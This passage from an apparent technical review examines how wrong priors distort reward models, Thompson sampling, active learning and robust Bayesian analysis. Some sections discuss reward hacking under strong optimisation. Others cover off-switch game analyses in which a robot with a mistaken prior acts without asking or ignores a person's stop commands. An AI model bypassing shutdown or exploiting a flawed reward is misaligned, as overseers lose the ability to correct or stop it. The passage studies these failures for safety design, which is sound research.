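Developers can also build a belief into the reward model's structure without naming any criteria. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, assume that only a few features of an answer matter and that each can only add to its reward:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_Kφ_K

Here θₖ is how strongly the answer shows feature k, and φₖ is how much that feature counts across all answers. Both have Gamma priors, which rule out negative values and can concentrate probability near zero, so that most features have little effect. The method models people's choices between answers with the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike a fixed rubric, these are priors in the Bayesian sense, so the comparisons update them. However, the method only approximates the posterior, and developers must tune the strength of the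 priors.

This prior is meant to reduce the influence of shortcuts such as length by limiting the model to a few features. In one test, the rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. That test can't show whether the Bayesian model undervalues long answers when people prefer them, a fault that Bu and colleagues found in two other corrections for length.

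The prior helped most when data were scarce or unreliable. On one benchmark, the Bayesian model did as well with 1,000 comparisons as the standard model did with 20,000. When 40% of the labels were wrong, it was up to 16.7 points more accurate. On new comparisons from the training source, its advantage was 5.4 points with 40,000 training comparisons and 4.9 with 400,000. The effect of an ordinary prior should have faded more with that much more data, so some of the gain may come from the model's structure, which more data doesn't change.

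The evidence is weaker for language models trained on this reward. Duan and colleagues trained two and tested them on eight benchmarks of general ability. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the individual scores in the same table give averages of 7.5 and 0.2. Two-thirds of the first model's gain came from one trivia test, and the second model scored nearly 12 points lower on a test of common sense. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the first model 51% of the time and its untrained version 31% of the time. Training on an ordinary reward model might have produced a similar improvement, but the human comparison didn't test this.

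## Wrong priors that steer data collection and action

A wrong prior can do lasting damage when a learner uses it to choose its own data. Suppose a news site starts by assuming that readers dislike long articles. It then rarely shows one, so it rarely gets the clicks that would correct the assumption. The same prior would only slow learning if the set of comparisons were fixed. The problem also arises when a system picks which questions to ask people, when training pushes a model towards high scores, and when a machine decides whether to wait for human approval.

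### Trying options by Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a popular way to choose between options while still learning about them. It repeats four steps:

1. Keep a posterior over the average reward of each option.
2. Draw one set of average rewards at random from that posterior.
3. Choose the option that is best in that draw.
4. Observe the result and update the posterior.

The learner therefore picks each option with the posterior probability that it is best. It tries uncertain options often and unpromising ones rarely, so the prior determines which data it gathers first.

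Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, put a limit on what a wrong prior can cost. They imagine a stream of tasks, such as new users of a news site, whose true rewards follow some distribution. One learner uses that distribution as its prior and another uses a wrong one. If each task lasts H decisions and the options' average rewards span a range of at most B, the second learner's expected loss relative to the first is at most

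2H² × B × ε

Here ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

The square comes from two factors of H in the proof. On average, the wrong prior changes the choice at each decision with probability at most 2ε, so the two learners' choices differ at some point in H decisions with probability at most 2Hε. After they first differ, the second learner can lose up to B on each of H decisions.

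No learner can lose more than BH in any case, so the bound says nothing once ε reaches 1/(2H).

| Decisions per task (H) | Bound at ε = 0.001, as a share of the largest possible loss | ε at which the bound says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | No information | 0.0005 |

These distances are small: two Gaussian priors of equal width are already 0.05 apart when their centres differ by an eighth of a standard deviation. The bound can't be tightened much in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound. Those cases need far more options than decisions, though, and most wrong priors will do less harm.

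A site with many past users can estimate the prior from them. Simchowitz and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a simulation with six options and ten decisions per task. Learning only each option's average reward performed much worse than using the true prior. Learning which options tend to be good together performed nearly as well as the true prior, but required thousands of earlier tasks.

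Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied how the loss depends on p, the prior probability given to a fixed true model of the rewards. With two options and two candidate models, the worst-case total loss over T decisions grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Cutting p from 10% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the worst-case loss by ten.

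For any fixed p, the loss per decision still shrinks toward zero as T grows, but it becomes small only once T is well above 1/p. A confident designer can easily set p so small that 1/p exceeds the number of decisions the system will ever make.

### A better option that the learner never tries

Suppose an assistant can answer in a familiar format that satisfies 50% of users or in a new format that is equally likely to satisfy 75% or 25%. The pessimistic designer gives the 75% figure a probability of one in a million. The assistant will make 1,000 decisions.

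Thompson sampling tries the new format only when it draws the 75% figure, so the chance that it ever does so is about one in a thousand. If the new format is the good one, the assistant almost certainly stays with the familiar format throughout and leaves about 250 more users unsatisfied than it needed to. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) present this construction in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, with the prior probability set at 1/T² for T decisions. They prove that the average loss per decision then stays above a fixed amount, however large T is.

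A learner that received feedback on the new format regardless of its own choices would recover quickly. Each satisfied user triples the odds that the format is good, and each unsatisfied one divides them by three. If the format is good, about 25 users are enough to bring odds of one in a million up to even. With the same prior, a learner using Thompson sampling would take a million decisions on average to try the format for the first time.

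The average delay doesn't shrink after the first try. If the first user is satisfied, which happens 75% of the time, the average wait for the second try falls to about 333,000 decisions. If not, it rises to three million, so the overall average is still a million. Liu and Li prove in general that, under the true model, the expected value of one divided by that model's posterior probability never changes.

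Forcing the assistant to try the new format 25 times would remove the trap. Over the 1,000 decisions, this can satisfy more than 200 additional users if the format is good, and satisfies about six fewer if it is bad. Forced tries are a poor remedy when a single bad outcome is intolerable.

A prior should still sometimes rule options out. With 100 articles and 1,000 decisions, Cai and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.48 on the loss per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Thompson sampling with a correct prior. If the headlines are informative enough to leave only ten plausible candidates, the bound falls to 0.24. A learner with many options and little time has to ignore most of them, and it needs the prior to choose which.

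### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

Keeping every prior probability well above zero doesn't help if all the candidate models are wrong. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze Thompson sampling with two options and two wrong models. Their example is a firm choosing between a high and a low price, and the table gives numbers for it.

| | Profit at high price | Profit at low price | Recommended price |
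|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 6 | High |
| Model 2 | 4 | 8 | Low |
| Truth | 8 | 9 | Low |

The high price is best under Model 1, and at that price the firm earns 8 on average, which is closer to Model 1's prediction. The low price is best under Model 2, and at that price the firm earns 9 on average, which is closer to Model 2's prediction. Each model gains support when the firm acts on it, so the firm eventually settles on one for good, and chance and the prior determine which. If it settles on Model 1, it earns 1 less per period than it would at the low price, and every new sale makes it more confident in Model 1.

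Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. In the self-defeating case, charging the price that is best under either model produces evidence against that model, so the firm switches between prices indefinitely, whatever its starting prior. When one model fits better at both prices, the firm settles on that model from any prior that gives both models some probability, although the price it then charges may be wrong. The starting prior therefore has a lasting effect only in the self-confirming case.

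### Questions chosen with the wrong model

A system that learns people's preferences can save their time by asking the questions it expects to reveal the most, but which questions it picks depends on the model it assumes. Suppose people rate answers of medium length 5, with ratings falling steadily to 0 for the shortest and longest answers. A system that assumes a straight-line relationship between length and rating will ask only about the two extremes, because those determine a line most precisely. Both get 0, so it predicts 0 for every length. Asking about random lengths would have led it to predict 2.5 everywhere, which is still wrong but has only a quarter of the mean squared error.

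Statisticians call this active learning bias. The gap in the data resembles an unidentified direction, but the learner's own assumption created it. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested for this bias in simulated choices about gambles. Each question gave a simulated person the choice to accept or decline a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. It selected 100 questions from a pool of 200, and the researchers scored its predictions on the whole pool.

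When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, chosen and random questions led to equally good predictions, but the chosen ones did so faster. The researchers then simulated people who followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows for distorted probabilities and loss aversion. For these people, the chosen questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The bias was generally larger when the assumed theory fitted less well.

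This is an error in the form of the model. A misplaced prior within a correct model would be less serious, because the answers to both kinds of question would eventually correct it. But designers usually choose a simple form for the reward because they believe preferences are simple, which is itself a prior.

Sloman and colleagues expected that assuming noisier choices would reduce the bias, for two reasons. A model that assumes more noise spreads out its predictions, so it is less badly wrong about any given answer, and that answer shifts its estimates less. It might also select better questions. In an earlier curve-fitting test, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise had removed the bias. The benefit was almost the same when they kept the questions selected by the model that assumed less noise, so nearly all of it came from the smaller shifts in the estimates. They report that assuming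 more noise also reduced the bias for gambles.

With extra noise, the learner gets less information from each answer, so chosen questions lose some of the efficiency that made them attractive. Another remedy they mention is mixing in some random questions. This produces data that can show the model is wrong, whereas extra noise only limits the damage.

### How optimisation magnifies a small error

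Training a language model on a learned reward also acts on a belief, and here the amount of harm depends on how hard the training pushes. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward for an answer as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the reward also credits, and α is the share of the reward that comes from q. For example, s could measure how confident an answer sounds if the designer mistakenly believes that confident-sounding answers are better.

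With the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation. The relative odds of two answers change by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards, so the effect of a fixed error in Δr grows exponentially with 1/β.

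Gans gives an example with three answers and α = 0.6.

| Answer | Probability before training | True acceptability (q) | Spurious feature (s) | Learned reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the reference model's own answers, this reward looks useful. It is positively correlated with true acceptability, and it correctly ranks the two common answers. Its only serious mistake is to put the rare third answer slightly ahead of the first. Applying the formula at different strengths gives these results:

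| β | Share of answer 3 | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Stronger optimisation shifts probability to the third. The learned reward rises from each row of the table to the next, so progress would appear steady to a developer who watched only that number.

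The outcome at full strength depends on a tiny difference in the reward. If α were 0.62 instead of 0.6, the first answer would have the highest reward, and the strongest optimisation would raise true acceptability to 0.9. Gans also proves that training never lowers true acceptability when the learned reward equals it. The safety of strong optimisation therefore depends on how accurately the reward model ranks the top answers, where it usually has the least data.

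New comparisons could reveal the mistake, but training changes how many of them can. If people compare two answers drawn at random from the model, 4% of comparisons pair the third answer with a different one before training, and 43% do at β = 0.005. At β = 0.002 only 0.2% do, because the model almost always gives the third answer. A developer who checks midway through training would probably catch the error, but one who checks only at the end needs comparisons with a reference policy.

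Gans recommends a larger β when a developer can't choose among answers after training. A larger β limits the damage from the spurious part, but the table shows that it can also reduce real improvement.

### Why uncertainty can make a machine accept being stopped

If training has already produced a system with the wrong goal, people may still be able to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have reason to let them. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the robot doesn't know. It has three choices:

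- Act at once, bypassing the person, for a value of U.
- Switch itself off, for a value of 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person either allows it, for a value of U, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0.

The robot's aim is to maximise the person's value. If the person always decides correctly, waiting gives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad, because the person's decision then provides useful information that the robot would lose by disabling the switch.

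Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 7, and waiting for the person to decide has an expected value of 9. If the person decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, which is still better than acting as long as e is below 18%. This margin depends heavily on the robot's prior.

| Probability the robot gives to harm | Highest human error rate at which it waits |
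|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of the person's preferences will wait only for someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and they also give a general formula for a robot with a Gaussian belief of mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. The robot has more reason to wait if it is uncertain or the person has good judgement, and less reason if it strongly expects the action to be good or bad.

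A robot is sometimes right to refuse to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't simply make every robot extremely uncertain. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched its real uncertainty, and adding more uncertainty lost more value when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

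### How a wrong prior removes that reason

Suppose the true chance of harm is 10%, the person errs 5% of the time, and the robot's prior puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. Waiting is worth 8.45 and acting is worth 7, but the robot calculates that acting is better. If it did propose the action, three independent decisions to stop it would raise its estimate of the chance of harm from 0.1% to 87%. But the robot's prior leads it to act without asking, so it never receives the decisions that would correct that prior. The same problem arose with the untried answer format, except that here the missing data is a person's judgement. The robot might still learn from the damage it causes, but by then the off switch has failed to prevent that damage.

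*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) examines what happens when a robot's model omits something people care about. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a reward with features for dust and battery use but none for noise. Its owner stops it one time in ten, whenever the baby is asleep. The robot sees the same dusty floor each time and can explain the stops only as mistakes, so it infers that its owner errs 10% of the time. By the table above, a robot that estimates a 1% chance of harm would then ignore the switch, even though every stop was correct. More data would only make it more confident in the 10% estimate.

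When people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences well can serve them better than one that follows every order literally, so Milli and colleagues didn't conclude that robots should always obey. To deal with missing features, they proposed giving the robot more features than it seems to need, since extra features tend to make it too obedient and missing ones not obedient enough. They also suggested checking whether the robot would disobey its first order. A robot with the right features can normally find a reward that makes a single order sensible, so one that would disobey is probably missing something. This check wouldn't catch the cleaning robot, because the first time its owner stops it, it could infer that the owner dislikes clean floors.

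Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* makes a broader objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Carey showed with small examples that a programming error in the reward function can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. For instance, if an error makes the prior assign zero probability to harm, a command to stop gives the robot no information, however often it is repeated. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, but the argument that the robot will accept one assumes that the designers got the prior and the features right. Carey therefore argued for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

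Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a misspecified model to future work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends their analysis to a robot that learns the person's preferences from messages. It confirms that the robot must be uncertain if it is to defer to a fallible person, and leaves open whether designers can build priors that favour deferring. One simple candidate is a floor on the probability of harm. In the example, a robot that never let this probability fall below 2.6% would always wait for a person who errs 5% of the time. The floor would protect against overconfidence and a prior of zero, but the robot would make many unnecessary requests. It would only partly answer Carey's objection, because a programmer would also have to set the floor correctly.

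## Measuring how far a conclusion depends on the prior

A designer often can't tell whether a prior is right, but can find out how much it matters by repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors. If they all lead to the same decision, the designer doesn't have to choose among them. This is the idea behind robust Bayesian analysis. *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 1994) defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Insua and Ruggeri, 2000) presents it as a reply to the traditional objection that Bayesian conclusions depend on subjective choices.

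The analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, applies Bayes' rule to each one, and reports the lowest and highest resulting probabilities of a hypothesis. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) calls these the lower and upper posterior probabilities. If the lower one is 0.8, the hypothesis has a posterior probability of at least 0.8 under every prior in the class.

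### Choosing the class

Suppose a person compares answers in two styles ten times and prefers style A seven times. A developer wants to know whether the person's true rate of preferring A is above one half. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is above one half is 0.89. How much this probability changes depends on which other priors the developer considers reasonable.

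The simplest class of priors varies the parameters of a familiar distribution. If the developer allows any Beta prior that is worth four comparisons and has a prior guess between 25% and 75%, the probability ranges from 0.71 to 0.95. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, considers such classes easy to compute and explain but warns that they may be too narrow.

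A band class sets a lower and an upper limit on the prior's density at every value. If the upper limit is twice the lower one throughout, the probability ranges from 0.80 to 0.94. Pericchi's main reservation about bands is that people find it hard to specify the limits.

An ε-contamination class mixes a base prior π₀ with some other distribution q:

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error the analyst thinks possible in the base prior. Setting ε to 0.1 suits a developer who is 90% sure of a prior and has no idea what should replace it if it is wrong.

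A designer may have an opinion about each of several reward weights but none about how the weights depend on each other. Giacomini and colleagues describe a class of joint priors, introduced by Lavine and colleagues in 1991, that keeps the prior for each parameter fixed and lets the dependence between parameters vary.

### The range under ε-contamination

Peter Huber derived the range for arbitrary contaminations in 1973, and Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, include a short proof. For a hypothesis H, let

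- p be its posterior probability under the base prior;
- m be the probability that the base prior gave to the observed data;
- M₁ be the highest probability that any value consistent with H gives to the data;
- M₀ be the highest probability that any value inconsistent with H gives to the data;
- k be ε / (1 − ε).

Then

highest probability of H = (p + kM₁/m) / (1 + kM₁/m)

lowest probability of H = p / (1 + kM₀/m)

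H is most probable when the prior puts all the contamination on the value within H that best predicts the data, and least probable when the prior puts it all on the best-predicting value outside H.

In the style example, the probability of seven choices out of ten is 1/11, or 0.091, under the flat prior. It is 0.267 if the true rate is 0.7, and 0.117 if the rate is 0.5, which fits the data best among the rates that contradict H. With ε = 0.1, the probability that the person prefers A therefore ranges from about 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the prior. A developer who only has to pick the more popular style can pick A without settling on a prior. A developer who wants 90% confidence before changing a default has to settle on one, because some priors in the class give more than 90% and others give less.

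Suppose the developer had started with a Beta(2,8) prior, equivalent to ten earlier comparisons in which the person chose A only twice. The base answer falls to 0.32, which favours B. The data had a probability m of only 0.0104 under this prior, so dividing by m greatly enlarges the effect of the contamination. The answer can range from about 0.14 to 0.82, so the decision isn't robust.

The developer can also ask how large ε must be before the decision changes. With the flat prior, A stays ahead until ε reaches 37.5%. With Beta(2,8), the choice of B can change once ε passes 1.4%, so the developer could rely on that prior only if they were nearly 99% sure of it.

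Arbitrary contaminations include some that nobody believes, such as one that puts 10% of the probability on a rate of exactly 0.7. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, therefore allowed only contaminations that leave the prior with a single peak in its original place. This restriction keeps the range fairly narrow, but the range still widens as the data move away from the prior. In one example, the base prior was a Gaussian centred on 0 with variance 2, the measurement had variance 1, and ε was 0.1. The posterior probability of the usual 95% interval stayed between 94.5% and 95.1% when the measurement was 1, but ran from 86.1% to 96.3% when it was 3.

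A band of priors can fail to reveal that a conclusion depends on the prior. With Beta(2,8) as the lower limit and twice that density as the upper limit, the probability that the person prefers A runs from 0.19 to 0.49, so every prior in the band favours B. They all give very little probability to high rates because the base prior does. A narrow range is reassuring only if the band includes priors that differ from the base prior where the base prior might be wrong.

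### Global and local sensitivity

These ranges measure global sensitivity, which covers a whole class of priors. Local sensitivity is the rate at which an answer changes when the prior changes slightly, a distinction that Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi (2006), in *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models*, take from the earlier literature. For a small contamination q, the rate of change in the probability of H is

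(m_q / m) × (p_q − p)

where m_q is the probability that q gives to the data and p_q is the posterior probability of H under q. Multiplying this rate by ε gives the approximate shift.

With the flat prior and all the contamination on a rate of 0.5, the rate of change is 1.29 × (0 − 0.887), or −1.14. At ε = 0.1 this predicts a probability of 0.77, close to the exact 0.78. With the Beta(2,8) prior and all the contamination on 0.7, the rate of change is 17.4, which at the same ε predicts an impossible probability of 2.06. The large rate of change correctly shows that the answer is fragile, but we can't use it to work out what the answer might become.

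Giacomini and colleagues prefer the global approach, partly because a range of probabilities is easier to interpret than a derivative. Computing a global range for a reward model with thousands of weights may take a lot of computation. A developer could use local sensitivity to find the few assumptions that affect the conclusion most, then refit the model with large changes to those.

### Prior–data conflict

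Beta(2,8) gave a wide range because the data would have been very surprising if that prior were right. Statisticians call this mismatch prior–data conflict. In 1980, George Box proposed checking a model by comparing the data with what the model and prior together predicted. In 2006, Evans and Moshonov refined the check to use only the part of the data that carries information about the unknown quantity. In the style example, that part is the number of times the person chose A.

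Their check adds up the probabilities, under the prior, of every result that is no more probable than the observed one. The only such results under Beta(2,8) are 7, 8, 9 and 10 choices of A, with probabilities of 1.04%, 0.35%, 0.09% and 0.01%. The total is about 1.5%, which indicates a conflict between the prior and the data. A flat prior makes all 11 possible counts equally likely, so the check gives 100% whatever the person chooses.

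Al-Labadi and Evans show that prior-data conflict and sensitivity to the prior are closely linked. They used a Beta(5,20) prior, which has a mean of 20%, and simulated 20 trials. With three successes, the conflict check gave 71%, and the data were only 1.4 times as probable under the best-fitting rate as under the prior. With 17 successes, the check gave about six in a million, and the ratio exceeded 46,000. At that ratio, an ε of 0.0001 is enough to raise the probability of a hypothesis that includes the best-fitting rate from almost zero to above 80%.

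One recommendation is to check the model of the data before the prior, because checking the prior is of little use if the model is wrong. For a reward model, the developer would begin with the model of how people choose, such as Bradley–Terry. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, their choices conflict with Bradley–Terry, and revising the prior over rewards won't resolve the conflict.

Checking each part of a prior separately can show which belief to revise. In another of Al-Labadi and Evans's simulations, the prior for an average was badly wrong but the prior for the variance was reasonable. Conclusions about the average were extremely sensitive to the prior, while an analysis of the variance based on the spread of the data remained stable.

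However, these checks can't find an error in a direction that the data don't identify. In the earlier example where accuracy and length always rose together, both designers guessed that the two weights summed to 1, but the sum estimated from the data was 3. The check gives 16% for the unsure designer and 5% for the confident one. The confident designer would get 5% whether the mistake was about accuracy or length.

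### Narrowing a wide range

The obvious response to a wide range is to collect more data. The table shows the probability that the person prefers A with the observed rate held at 70% and ε at 0.1.

| Choices of A | Flat base prior | Beta(2,8) base prior |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.78 to 0.91 | 0.14 to 0.82 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| 35 of 50 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |
| 70 of 100 | above 0.999 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

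By 50 comparisons, the whole range supports A, even for the class built around the contrary prior. But under that prior, the range is slightly wider after 20 comparisons than after ten. Data can also make a range wider than it was before any observations, which *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) calls dilation. Under the flat prior, the first ten comparisons widen the range from 0.10 (0.45 to 0.55) to 0.14, but they still help the developer because they move the whole range above one half.

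Collecting more comparisons can make a conflict between the prior and the data easier to see but less important to the decision. If the true rate is 70%, the check on Beta(2,8) tends towards 0.04% as comparisons accumulate, while the choice of A becomes more secure. A developer can then be sure that the prior was wrong but does not need to correct it for this decision.

When more data would cost too much, the developer can try to refine the prior. For example, if the ten imagined comparisons behind Beta(2,8) come from other users, they should probably get less weight for this person. But someone who revises a prior after seeing the data may move it towards the data and count the same evidence twice.

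Berger and Berliner studied a formal version of this step, which selects the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable. With arbitrary contaminations, that prior puts the whole 10% on a rate of exactly 0.7. In the style example it gives a probability of 0.82, the top of the range, and reporting only this number would hide the fact that other priors in the class gave 0.14. Berger and Berliner also considered contaminations with restricted shapes, which rule out a spike at 0.7. A developer can avoid some of the problem by specifying a mixture prior that includes a broad alternative before looking at the data.

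### Choosing by worst case

Sometimes a developer has to act while the range is still wide. One rule is to find each action's highest expected loss across the priors in the class, then choose the action for which that loss is lowest.

Suppose that using the wrong style gives a loss of 1 and asking further questions that settle the matter gives a loss of 0.4. With the class of priors around Beta(2,8), the worst expected loss is 0.86 for choosing A and 0.82 for choosing B, so asking is the better choice under the rule. With the class around the flat prior, the worst expected loss for choosing A is 0.22, so the developer needn't ask.

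Giacomini and colleagues distinguish two versions of the rule. The conditional version, used here, finds the worst prior after the data are observed. The unconditional version chooses one plan in advance, covering every dataset that might arise, to minimise the worst average loss. Under suitable conditions, the unconditional version never chooses a plan when another would do better whatever the truth is. The conditional version lacks this guarantee but is much easier to compute.

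Both versions can make the developer spend too much on questions. If Beta(2,8) is a sound prior, choosing B has an expected loss of only 0.32, so a developer who pays 0.4 to ask is guarding against priors that may be absurd. The cost grows with the class of priors. Pericchi points out that the class of all distributions usually gives a range from 0 to 1, whatever the data. With that class, the developer in the example would keep paying for questions however many answers had already come in. *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"* (Bonhomme, 2019) raises the related concern that a worst case over a large class may be uninformative.

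Bickel (2017), in *Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity*, offers a compromise that needs only one prior. The method raises each loss to a power Δ before averaging over the posterior, which makes large losses count for more. A Δ of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian choice. As Δ grows, the choice approaches the one with the smallest worst-case loss over all values the posterior still allows.

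Suppose that wrongly choosing A is five times as bad as wrongly choosing B. A developer using ordinary Bayesian inference picks A if the odds in its favour exceed 5. If the person chose A seven times out of ten, a flat prior gives odds of 7.8, so the developer picks A. With Δ = 2, Bickel's suggested default, the square root of the odds must exceed 5. It is only 2.8, so the developer picks B. If the person chose A 35 times out of 50, the square root is about 21, and the developer picks A. An infinite Δ would favour B however often the person chose A. Bickel proves that, for any finite Δ, the extra caution disappears as the posterior concentrates on the truth. This is attractive for a single preference rate, but it gives no protection if the posterior concentrates on the wrong reward.

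### Bounds for unidentified quantities

Giacomini and colleagues review Giacomini and Kitagawa's method for quantities the data can't determine. The method uses a single prior for the part of the problem the data can identify and every possible prior for the rest, subject to any constraints the analyst is willing to defend.

In the accuracy-and-length example, the comparisons identify only the sum of the two weights. Suppose the posterior for this sum has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the developer is confident that neither weight is negative. Depending on the prior, the posterior mean of the length weight can then be anything from 0 to 3. The shortest interval with at least 95% probability under every such prior runs from 0 to about 3.5. The confident designer's ordinary 95% interval, with infinite data, ran only from about −0.2 to 0.2.

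With the sum fixed at 3, the difference in score between a short, accurate answer and the long, inaccurate one from the earlier example is 3 − 4w, where w is the length weight. This difference ranges from 3 down to −9, so the ranking isn't robust. But the short answer wins whenever w is below 0.75, so the developer only needs good evidence that w is below 0.75, not an exact prior for length.

Allowing every prior may be too cautious for a designer who partly trusts a more specific one. Giacomini and colleagues describe a way to average the two approaches. If the designer gives half the weight to a model in which length is worthless and half to the full set of priors, the posterior mean of w ranges from 0 to 1.5. If both models predict the same comparisons, data will never change these weights. The designer can also limit the set to priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of a benchmark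 prior, but must then justify the choice of distance.

### Policies that guard against bad rewards

Researchers in reward learning have mostly applied worst-case thinking to the rewards within one posterior, as with the cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead of to a class of priors. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Brown, Niekum and Petrik argued that planning for the worst possible reward makes behaviour too conservative, while planning for the average ignores risk. Their method maximises a mixture of the two aims:

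w × (average return) + (1 − w) × (average return over the worst part of the posterior)

The second average is the conditional value at risk. The designer chooses w and how much of the posterior counts as the worst part.

The action in the off-switch example was worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, an average of 7. Suppose a safe alternative is always worth 4. In the worst 20% of the posterior, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, so its average there is −5. The robot therefore takes the risky action only if w is above 0.75. Javed, Brown and colleagues extended the approach to continuous control problems in 2021 by training policies with gradients.

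This protection works only if the posterior gives the bad outcome enough probability. If a wrong prior puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, the risky action's average over the worst 20% of outcomes is 9.85, and the robot takes it at every value of w. Adding a 10% contamination in which harm is certain raises the chance of harm to 10.1% and lowers that average to −5.1. The risky action's overall average is still 6.97, so the robot chooses the safe alternative only if the designer also gives enough weight to the worst outcomes.

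For language models, developers can train several reward models and optimise a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This would be expected if pretraining acts as a prior, because members with the same pretraining are then like a class of nearly identical priors, and their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good.

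### What a sensitivity report would contain

Developers rarely report how sensitive a language-model reward model is to its prior, and the closest published examples had other purposes. Christian and colleagues in effect varied the inherited prior when they compared base models. Aczel and colleagues varied their priors systematically, but they were ranking whole systems, not scoring individual answers.

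A useful report could be short:

- **The base prior.** This includes the pretrained model, any rubric or hand-written reward, and the regularisation penalty, with its strength expressed in comparisons where possible.
- **The class.** The developer should choose it before looking at the preference data and explain why it includes priors that differ where the base prior is most doubtful.
- **The effect on decisions.** Average accuracy could hide this. More informative figures would be the share of answer pairs that keep the same ranking under every prior, and how often best-of-N sampling picks the same answer.
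- **The smallest change that matters.** For a few high-stakes rankings, such as refusing or helping with a dangerous request, the report would state how much contamination reverses them.
- **Conflicts and gaps.** The report would give the results of checks on the human model and on each part of the prior, along with bounds for any direction that the comparisons barely cover.

Much of this takes little compute when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because each new prior requires only another regularised logistic regression. Varying the pretrained model takes far more, since the developer has to train a new reward model each time. Measuring the effect on behaviour also means training a language model on each reward, so a developer might do it only for the priors that produce the most different rewards. The answer pairs whose ranking changes from one prior to another are good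 candidates for the next round of human comparisons.

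## Priors that data can overrule

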